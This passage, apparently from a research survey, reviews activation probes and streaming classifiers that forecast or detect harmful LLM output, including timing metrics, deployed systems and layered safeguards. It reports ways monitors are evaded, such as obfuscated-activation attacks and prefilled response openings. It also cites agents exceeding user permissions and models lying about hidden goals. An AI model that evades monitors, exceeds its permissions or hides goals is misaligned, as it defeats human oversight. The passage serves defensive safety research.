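Suppose all the harmful responses to prompt A begin with "Sure" and all the refusals begin with "I". Then p is 0.3 before the model samples the first token and either 1 or 0 afterward. A detector that waits for one token can catch 30 of the 31 harmful responses without a false alarm. If every response begins with "The", waiting for one token doesn't help.

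*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads the activations just after the first response token. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B write full responses to prompts from five safety datasets. Three other language models judged each response, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. The labels therefore describe what the model wrote, but they leave out borderline cases. Requiring agreement removed 122 of Llama's 550 responses on HarmEval, one of the datasets.

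ForeSight first trains a linear classifier at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. It keeps the activation values to which the classifier gives the largest weights, groups those that rise and fall together across the training examples, and averages each group. It then joins the averages from the chosen layers, giving more weight to layers that did well in validation, and passes the result to a small neural network. For Llama on HarmEval, this reduces 92,160 numbers to 648.

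When Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, F1 ranged from about 64 to 83. The reported scores match the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. Together with the accuracies, they imply the following counts for four of the ten tests.

| Model and dataset | F1 | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmEval | 78.5 | 27 of 34 | 11 of 52 |
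| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 73.7 | 34 of 59 | 12 of 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 72.0 | 6 of 16 | 3 of 161 |
| Qwen3-8B, HarmEval | 83.1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 93 |

The highest score thus rests on a single harmful response. The Llama results are more informative and show a modest ability to forecast, with false-positive rates of 12% and 21%. When Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, the average F1 ranged from 42 to 72. A score of 42 is close to useless, because a detector that never flags anything scores 38 on the Llama HarmEval test.

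ForeSight does more than recognise harmful requests. HarmEval consists of harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged every harmful request would also flag refusals. But some harmful requests are more likely than others to get an answer, and a detector could learn which kinds from the prompt alone. One type of error that Wang and colleagues describe suggests that ForeSight may rely partly on the prompt in this way. It sometimes flags a safe reply to a sensitive prompt, apparently because the early activations reflect the risk in the request.

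The comparison with text classifiers doesn't resolve this. Wang and colleagues say that they gave several language models the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. But in their printed instructions, they tell the classifier that it will see only the opening of the response and should prefer "safe" if the opening is ambiguous. Ten tokens of a response are nearly always ambiguous, so these classifiers were bound to miss many harmful responses. RoBERTa, the only text classifier trained on the same labels, also saw only the first ten response tokens, and on some datasets it labeled every response harmless. A fairer test would train a text classifier on the prompt plus the first token, since ForeSight's activations contain information about both. Without that test, the results show that early activations help to predict harm, but not that they predict it better than the text does.

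ForeSight's use of many layers seems to help. On Llama, its average F1 over the five datasets was 73, compared with 61 for a probe on the last layer alone. Wang and colleagues found lower accuracy when they moved the detector back to the last prompt token, and took this as evidence that the first response token adds information. It probably does, but they didn't retrain the detector for the new position, which may explain some of the drop.

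They also tried using the forecast to prevent harm. They took 25 HarmEval prompts to which Llama had given a harmful response, and redrew the first token when ForeSight gave it a high risk score. ForeSight found a low-risk first token for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the 25 final responses were safe. They did not compare this with redrawing the token at random, which would also have made some responses safe, so ForeSight's contribution is unclear. The experiment does show that many of these harmful responses were not settled by the prompt, since the same prompts could lead to safe ones.

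### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Their first token usually begins this reasoning, so it may reveal very little about the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the reasoning models it studied tended to open with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", whether or not they later refused. In the last few layers, these words displaced words typical of a refusal. The final-layer activation therefore encoded the next token but revealed little about whether the model would refuse. Probes on other layers might still predict this better.

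Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how forecasts of a response's safety improve as the reasoning proceeds. They gave harmful requests to open models that other developers had fine-tuned on maths and science reasoning, which had weakened the models' safety training. They trained a linear probe on the final-layer activation at the last token of each sentence of reasoning to predict whether the answer would be safe. Every request was harmful, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising harmful requests.

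The probe had an F1 of about 50 before it saw any of the reasoning, and the score rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. F1 here measures how well the probe finds safe answers, which were the minority. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning for a reliable prediction. "Reliable" seems too strong, because the probe made many mistakes even with all of the reasoning.

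The probe beat the text-based monitors, including GPT-4.1 and people who read the reasoning. It scored 69 on the StrongReject benchmark, compared with 52 for the best text monitor. The reasoning often misled readers. In one example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but then gave harmful instructions. The result also shows that final-layer activations can carry information about text many sentences ahead.

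Another experiment suggests that some models shift away from refusing only near the end of their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to give each token of the reasoning a refusal score. For most of the reasoning, the score was about as high in models that did poorly on safety tests as in safer models. At the end, it dropped sharply in the less safe models, but dropped little or even rose in the safer ones. A monitor relying on this score halfway through would have predicted that the less safe models would refuse.

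This appears to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that the outcome is fairly predictable halfway through. The training data may explain part of the difference. Chan and colleagues trained their probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered. The refusal probe's training data contrasted refusals of harmful requests with answers from ordinary conversations. Its score may therefore have stayed high partly because the request was harmful, not because the model was still going to refuse.

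Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that whether a reasoning model refuses depends on the text of its reasoning as well as on its activations. Since the software samples that text token by token, some of the decision may not exist in any form when the model finishes reading the prompt. An operator who hides the reasoning from users can check the activations once the reasoning is finished and still act before the user sees the first word of the answer.

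## Warning before harm begins and recognising it afterwards

As a model writes its response, a monitor gets a new activation with every token and can update its score. Many evaluations measure whether the monitor flags harmful responses but not when. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts a response as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any point, so a monitor can get a perfect score even if its first alarm comes after the model has finished explaining how to build a bomb.

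The final-layer argument implies only that a detector can recognise harm as the model writes it, or one token sooner. To find out whether real monitors warn earlier than that, researchers have to mark where the harm begins and compare the timing of the alarms with that point.

### Three tasks for a monitor

De Negri and colleagues call the first token of a failure its onset, and sort the jobs a monitor can do by their relation to it:

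- In response classification, the monitor judges the whole text once the model has stopped writing.
- In failure detection, it notices a failure that has already begun.
- In early warning, its alarm comes before the onset.

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token business plan. The plan is harmless until token 600, where it starts explaining how to hide fees from customers. Three monitors score every token, and each raises an alarm the first time its score exceeds 0.5.

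| Monitor | Token 100 | Token 300 | Token 580 | Token 600 (onset) | Token 640 | Token 900 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 300 tokens before the onset |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 20 tokens before |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 40 tokens after |

Researchers often calculate AUROC for whole responses from each response's highest token score, which is 0.95 for all three monitors here. If other harmful responses get similar scores and no harmless response exceeds 0.4, each monitor has a perfect AUROC of 1. But only A and B give the operator a chance to stop the plan before it turns harmful.

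De Negri and colleagues produced the same effect with a real probe by altering its scores. The first alarm came before the onset in about 2% of the failing responses when they kept only the highest score in each response, and in 96% when they shuffled the scores within each response. AUROC was 0.999 in both cases, because neither change affects the highest score.

Medicine has a similar problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on predictions made before doctors had started to test for sepsis or treat it. Part of the model's apparent skill may have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

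### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol called PREWARN, for "pre-onset warning evaluation". It needs a score for every token, a label for every response and an onset for every failing one. In their experiments, the threshold τ comes from a false-alarm budget, the share of healthy responses that may raise any alarm. PREWARN then calculates:

first alarm = the first token t with score(t) ≥ τ

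lead = the median of (first alarm − onset), over failing responses that raise an alarm.

A negative lead means that the typical first alarm precedes the onset. The early-warning rate is the share of these same responses whose first alarm comes before the onset.

Some alarms will precede the onset by luck, especially if onsets tend to come late. PREWARN therefore compares the early-warning rate with that of random alarms, which have the same budget but flag each token with a fixed small probability.

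PREWARN also measures warning coverage, the share of tokens flagged in the 256 positions just before the onset. This number can mislead when read alone, because a monitor that flags 20% of tokens throughout a response would have a warning coverage of 20% even if its score did not change as the failure approached. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare it with the share of tokens flagged earlier in the same responses.

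### A test on repetition loops

They studied repetitive degeneration rather than harmful content. In this failure, a model gets stuck repeating a phrase or pattern until it reaches its token limit.

They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered maths, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that had reached the limit, decided which were loops and quoted the place where each loop began. Human reviewers then checked all 1,024 judged responses in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, depending on the model, and kept Claude's starting point for 74% to 92% of the confirmed loops. Only one person read each response, so the study doesn't show how often two reviewers would agree on where a loop began.

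The main monitors were linear probes on one layer, trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset and continuing after it. A "frozen" probe reads the model's ordinary activations. An "adapted" probe adds small trainable components to the layers below it, which make the signal easier to read but require a second pass through those layers.

AUROC barely distinguished good monitors from useless ones. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response hits the token limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on every model, although its alarm typically came about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the onset. Comparing layers by AUROC would also have missed nearly all of the difference between them on Apertus, where the frozen probe's AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer but its warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

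The next table gives the results for the frozen probes, each at the layer that did best on validation data.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in the main test set | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Early-warning rate, 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Same, for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm, 5% budget | 172 tokens before | 137 before | 108 after |
| Early-warning rate, 1% budget | 43% | 18% | 8% |
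| Median first alarm, 1% budget | 38 tokens after | 250 after | 300 after |
| Early-warning rate on new kinds of prompt, 5% budget | 46% | 20% | 12% |

With the adapted probes included, the median first alarm on Apertus and Llama came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset, but this early warning depended on a looser limit on false alarms. When only 1% of healthy responses could raise an alarm, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, for both frozen and adapted probes.

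The last row of the table gives results on competitive programming and a set of medical questions, both of which De Negri and colleagues kept out of training and validation. The frozen probes' early-warning rate fell on all three models, and their first alarm typically came after the loop had begun. The adapted probes did better, and on Apertus they warned before almost all of the 24 loops.

Part of the drop may come from the threshold. It was set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy responses, but on the new prompts the frozen probes raised them on only about 0.3%. The threshold was in effect much stricter there, and the early-warning rates were close to those on the familiar prompts with a 1% limit. Recalibrating the threshold for the new prompts might recover some of the warnings.

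Adaptation more than doubled warning coverage on every model but raised the early-warning rate much less. Many of the extra flags were in responses that already had an alarm before the onset. Adaptation can make existing information more usable for a linear probe but can't add new information, so De Negri and colleagues suggest that on Mistral the signal of a coming loop may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

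They also tested six simple rules that need no training, including measures of how often recent words repeat and how confidently the model predicts the next token. At the 5% budget, none warned much more often than random alarms. This is partly because they placed the onset at the first token of the first cycle, when nothing has repeated yet, so a rule that counts repetitions can hardly fire in time. The probes beat these simple rules, but without a text classifier trained on the same labels, we can't tell whether activations beat text.

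Response length may also explain some of the warnings. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that partly tracks length could give useful warnings without detecting anything specific to loops.

### From loops to harmful content

The point about AUROC also applies to harmful content, because it follows from how researchers calculate the score, but the lead times do not. A loop may develop from the model's own earlier text, whereas a harmful passage often answers a request that the monitor could read from the start. Harm might therefore be easier to predict than a loop, though it might be harder if it emerges only from a long chain of reasoning.

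The onset of harm is also harder to mark. In a response that explains how to make a poison, an annotator could place the onset at the offer to help, at the list of ingredients, or at the first step a reader couldn't easily have guessed. If those come at tokens 1, 40 and 150, an alarm at token 100 is 99 tokens late, 60 tokens late or 50 tokens early, depending on the annotator's choice.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in QwenGuardTest, a benchmark whose annotators marked the sentence where each response becomes unsafe. That sentence usually opens with neutral words, so its first token is a poor choice for where the harm begins, and no one has marked the exact token. In 91% of the 813 unsafe responses the paper uses, the marked sentence is the first one. A monitor that warns in time therefore has almost no response to read, and has to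 rely on the prompt and perhaps the first few words, much as ForeSight does.

A late alarm can also matter more for a harmful response than for a loop. On Mistral, the frozen probe raised an alarm on 99% of loops, typically 108 tokens after the onset. The loop usually had thousands of tokens still to run, so stopping it there prevents nearly all the waste. But a harmful response could give a short set of dangerous instructions within 108 tokens. De Negri and colleagues suggest that, because a missed harmful response can do more damage than a false alarm, an operator could hold the share of missed failures at a chosen level instead of the share of false alarms. They leave tests on harmful content to future work.

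### Probes on the first few response tokens

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) examines attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, so that the model continues from an apparent agreement to help. According to the paper, monitors and defences that decide before generation missed many of these attacks because the activations at that point resembled those of a harmless exchange.

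Mitra instead let the model write five tokens, averaged their activations at one layer and applied a linear probe. If the probe's score exceeded 0.5, the system replaced the response with a refusal. The paper, which first appeared in June 2026, reported AUROCs of 0.968 to 1.000 on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters.

These figures can't be used as evidence, because in November 2026 Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including the missed attacks and the probe's performance. Reading the first response tokens may still be a good idea, but this paper's results can't show whether it works.

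The choice of harmless examples would have been a problem even with correct code. The main test for false alarms used only 50 harmless prompts. In a larger training set for the probe, all 600 harmful examples had a supplied opening, but only 15 of the 45 harmless ones did. A probe could do well on such data by recognising an eager opening, whatever came after it. Mitra raised this possibility in the original version, noting that some of the chosen probes read layer 1, where the model has done very little processing. A better comparison would put the same openings on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

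Mitra's note exempts a theoretical argument from the correction. If a defence acts only when an activation lies outside a region of harmless activations, it will miss any attack whose activation falls inside that region. This is true almost by definition and, as Mitra recognises, holds whether the defence checks once or at every token. It also applies to the proposed probe, since a linear probe divides activations into a harmful and a harmless region. The argument is therefore no reason to expect a probe on response tokens to be safe from an attacker who targets it.

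### Monitors that read the text as it appears

Text classifiers can also run during generation, and researchers have published more timing figures for them. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to score each new token of another model's response. Each monitor stops the response once it has flagged four tokens as harmful, whether or not they are consecutive.

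For training, Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence of a response as harmful or harmless. They then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as a harmful word. They admit that this shortcut can miss subtler kinds of harm.

Training on unfinished text greatly reduced false alarms. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained on complete responses but applied after every token, wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless responses. The purpose-built monitor of the same size wrongly flagged about 2% and caught 97% of the harmful responses.

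On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after reading 18% of it. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the harm had already begun by then. It probably had, because the monitor was trained to flag words in harmful sentences and stops a response only after four flags.

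The make-up of the dataset supports the same conclusion. Its harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 416 words, a third of them labelled harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the responses. The first 18% of an average response, about 75 words, would therefore include about 25 harmful ones. This is a rough estimate, since responses vary a lot. One response in the dataset sorts some numbers and writes a poem about the ocean before it explains how to break into someone's email account. Stopping that response a third of the way through would be early, but if a response is harmful from its first sentence, stopping it at 18% would be late.

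The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard that labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as the main model writes it. According to Kavumba and colleagues, its developers trained it to find the earliest token at which the response becomes unsafe, and labelled all earlier tokens safe. It is therefore a failure detector by design. De Negri and colleagues note that the developers' own timing test gives no credit for alarms before the first unsafe sentence.

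Kavumba and colleagues instead trained a monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast. For each partial response in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each. A safety classifier scored the 16 completed responses, and the average became the target:

target = (1/16) × Σ harm(prompt, partial response, continuation).

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. This target estimates the chance of harm given the prompt and the tokens so far, so a partial response such as "To build a bomb, first you must" can get a high target before it contains any instructions. A harmless opening gets a low target even if the original response later turned harmful. The continuations come from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the estimate may be wrong for a monitored model that behaves differently.

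Kavumba and colleagues timed the two monitors' alarms on QwenGuardTest by sentence, not by the share of the response read, and counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter versions, with Qwen3Guard set to treat controversial text as unsafe.

| Monitor | On time | Late | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
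| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

These figures don't show how often the harm had already begun when the alarm came, because an alarm counts as on time anywhere from the first word of the response to the last word of the unsafe sentence. Every response in this test is unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every response immediately would score 100%. But on a separate set of harmless responses with alarming vocabulary, StreamGuard flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard 4.6%, so StreamGuard's advantage doesn't seem to come from flagging indiscriminately.

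The advantage does not seem to come from earlier alarms either. When the monitors flagged a response at all, about 97% of StreamGuard's alarms and 98% of Qwen3Guard's were on time. StreamGuard did better overall because it missed fewer responses. Forecasting may still have made some alarms come earlier within the first unsafe sentence, but this test can't detect that.

Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the highest of the 16 harm scores as the target instead of the average. The share of alarms that came on time rose to 95.1%, but the monitor now flagged 6.8% of the harmless responses.

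## What a safeguard gains by reading activations, and by acting early

Suppose a 32-layer model takes 20 milliseconds to generate each token. A probe at layer 16 gives its result about 10 milliseconds sooner than a probe at layer 32. A 500-token response takes 10 seconds, so an alarm at the end of the prompt comes 10 seconds sooner than one at the end of the response. Detecting harm at an earlier token can therefore save a thousand times as much time as detecting it at an earlier layer.

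The 10 ms hardly matter to a safeguard, because the software can run a final-layer probe before it releases the token. Khatri and colleagues report that their final-layer probe took less than 1 ms. An operator can choose the layer where the probe is most accurate, even if it is the last one.

The 10 seconds matter if harm can happen during them. An early alarm also saves the computation needed to finish the response, but not much in total when alarms are rare. If a monitor stops 0.05% of responses, as Anthropic's did in its trial on live traffic, stopping them all at the first token would save only about 0.05% of the computation used to generate responses.

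### Four places to intervene

The table compares four designs for a 500-token response at 20 ms per token.

| Design | Added delay | Extra computation | Harm let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block before generation | Under 1 ms with a probe, up to about 1.4 s with a separate model | One check of the prompt | Harm that the detector can't predict from the prompt |
| Stop mid-stream | None, or about one sentence with a buffer | A check at every token or sentence | Missed harm, and text shown before the alarm |
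| Hold the whole response | About 10 s | One check of the full text | Missed harm only |
| Check each tool call before it runs | About 0.15 to 1.6 s per call | One check per call | Missed calls only |

Blocking before generation keeps the user from seeing any harmful output, and a probe adds almost no delay. Separate guard models are slower, and Khatri and colleagues cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn. But at that point the detector has only the prompt, so it can't tell which runs of that prompt would be harmful and which would be useful.

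A detector that works mid-stream can use the response as well as the prompt, but the user receives everything generated before the alarm. An alarm at token 90 comes after 1.8 seconds. Few people could read 90 tokens in that time, but a program could save them. Li and colleagues let the operator choose how many tokens must be flagged to stop a response. A higher number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

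A short buffer helps. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier that checks each finished sentence while the main model writes the next one. The user sees only sentences that have passed. A 25-token first sentence appears after about half a second plus the time for the check. Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point. That rate would be far too high for a system that blocks whatever it flags, although the benchmarks contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

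An operator who holds back the whole response releases harm only if the detector misses it. The detector can read the final layer or the text, and it doesn't matter whether the harm began at token 5 or token 450. The cost is the wait. Khatri and colleagues give the total delay for a system with separate filters as

delay = prompt filter + model + response filter + 2 × network delay.

With 150 ms for each filter and 20 ms for the network, the total is 10.34 seconds. Replacing the filters with probes would save about a third of a second, and the user would still wait 10 seconds for the model. A 10-second wait may be acceptable for a report that someone will open an hour later, but it would be irritating in a chat.

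Khatri and colleagues argue that an attack has already succeeded by the time an external filter sees the response. This is true if the user has seen the response too, but the response can't hurt anyone while the operator is still holding it back.

### Checking commands before they run

The same reasoning applies to tool calls, where the wait is shorter. A model writes a 50-token command in about a second, and the command does no damage until the software executes it.

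The delay from safety checks adds up when an agent takes many steps. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured this delay on 277 tool-use steps by an agent built on GPT-5.5. Without any check, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step. A guard model that wrote out its decision and a reason added 1.57 seconds, while Llama Guard 3, which gives only a verdict, added 0.15 seconds. Over 100 steps, the first would add 157 seconds and the second 15 seconds to the agent's own time of about six minutes.

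*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) recommends a single check just before the agent delivers its final reply, because an agent may make hundreds of calls. The detector can then judge the reply together with all the actions that led to it. But by then the agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email, so the check can only protect the user from the reply.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a compromise used in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check, partly because the user can review and reverse the edits. A text classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to approve something dangerous.

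The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the commands it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless commands, and the longer reasoning reduced this to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a mistake that an earlier alarm would not correct.

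False alarms do little harm here, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something else. The agent stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this mode is now the default on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

### Anthropic's probe for unfinished responses

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works mid-stream. To train its probe to judge unfinished responses, Cunningham and colleagues weight the training loss at each token by

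weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ),

where z(t) is the probe's smoothed score at token t (the 16-token average), the sum runs over all scored tokens s, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2 at three positions. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so training hardly penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the 2 would again get nearly all the weight, and training would push it down hard. This weighting suits a system in which one false alarm blocks the rest of the response.

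The probe reads activations from every layer, including the last, so it loses any advantage of reading only the earlier layers, but it is more accurate. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, it let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

In the live trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two raw scores:

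final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

For example, a probe score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and a classifier score of −3 corresponds to a 5% probability. The combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to 44%.

The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. They also paid outside testers to look for attacks that would work on more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next table gives the results for four versions of the system.

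| System | Relative computing cost | Attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although part of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering. There is only weak evidence that it is also more robust. Testers found one attack in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the rate for the two text classifiers, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

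### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues developed cyberattack probes for Gemini that read only the user's input, so the probes can block a request before Gemini starts responding. The researchers did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

Their main difficulty was long prompts, which can contain a million tokens of mostly harmless code and only one short malicious request. Instead of averaging over the whole prompt, the probe they selected computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

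score = the maximum, over t, of Σ a(j) × v(j) / Σ a(j), with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here v(j) is the score for token j, and a(j) is a weight the probe computes from the activation. The full version combines ten such sets of scores and weights. This table compares it with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify the text.

| Error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
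|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack requests missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the weighted error, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues trained the probe only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

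The best results came from combining the probe with Gemini. The system used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either detector alone, though with wide error bars. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama classifier on every case worked no better than a system that ran it only on the 40% where a probe was least certain.

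The Anthropic system and the Gemini probes both show that activation monitors can save a great deal of computation. The Anthropic system recognises harm mainly as the model writes it, and the Gemini probes recognise harmful requests, so neither depends on predicting a harmful response from a harmless-looking start.

### Whether activations add anything to the text

A cheaper detector is useful even if it makes the same mistakes as a text classifier. To catch more harm in combination with one, it has to make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for how often two detectors miss the same input:

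both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are their separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each detector misses 10% of harmful cases. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.6, they miss 6.4%.

The detector in the final-layer argument misses exactly what its judge misses. Their misses therefore have a correlation of 1, and the pair misses 10%, the same as the judge alone. Any improvement has to come from something outside that argument, such as a probe that is trained differently or reads other layers.

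Anthropic's results suggest that such an improvement is possible. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to a text classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second text classifier. But the probe used activations from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers used smaller models. The probe may make different mistakes because the model is larger, not because it has access to the original activations.

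Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including two probes, on two older open models. The safeguards' failures overlapped, but no pair's failures overlapped clearly more than those of two repeated tests with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When they estimated the full stack's performance from separate tests of its parts, they underestimated how much harm it let through, so an operator has to test the combined system.

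Khatri and colleagues make a stronger case for activations, arguing that internal states are a richer source of information than the prompt and response, and that an attacker who can only send prompts has no access to them. Final-layer activations contain more information than the sampled text, but that doesn't guarantee a better detector. Their own probe did slightly better than the text classifier WildGuard on AEGIS 2.0 (F1 of 83.5 against 81.9) and slightly worse on BeaverTails.

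Outsiders can't read the activations of a closed model, though anyone can read those of an open one. Khatri and colleagues leave tests of robustness to future work. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attacks could reduce probes' recall from 100% to zero while the model still produced harmful output, although evading the monitors lowered its performance on a complex task.

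The clearest case for reading activations is one where the text can't show whether a model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two models that denied having a particular hidden goal. One was lying, because it had been trained to have that goal, and the other was telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, a judge reading the text had no basis for telling them apart. A probe on their activations, trained mostly on other kinds of falsehood, separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

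The models differed in their weights, which affect the activations even when the words are the same. The final-layer argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that harm depends only on the text. The probes' advantage was much smaller when the text did contain evidence. On SHADE-Arena, where agents pursue hidden side tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that read only the agent's actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed.

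### Replaying the conversation

The model computes its activations from the text, so anyone with the weights and the full conversation can rerun it and get nearly the same activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a monitor gains from the original run by training monitors on the original activations and on activations from altered replays.

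The main task was to detect when a user's opinion had changed a model's answer. The researchers gave models personal stories from an online forum and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Each model answered A or B without written reasoning, once with a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong" and once without it. The researchers kept the cases in which the model agreed with the hint, and the monitor had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint.

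The monitor is a small set of trainable weights added to the model and switched on only after the model has answered. The model is then asked whether the hint changed its answer. The monitor reads the keys and values that every layer stored during the conversation. The top layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so the monitor never reads the conversation's final-layer activations. Its results therefore concern the original computation as a whole.

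Oldfield and colleagues compared monitors trained on the original conversation with monitors trained on three kinds of replay:

- In the paraphrased version, another model reworded the story.
- In the serialised version, the words stayed the same, but the whole conversation appeared inside a single user message.
- In the system-prompted version, the conversation stayed the same, but a message at the start explained that it was a replay.

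Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The researchers also tested a simple score that uses only the difference between the log-probabilities of A and B in that run. If the model only narrowly preferred the hinted answer, the hint probably changed its answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
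|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialised replay | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
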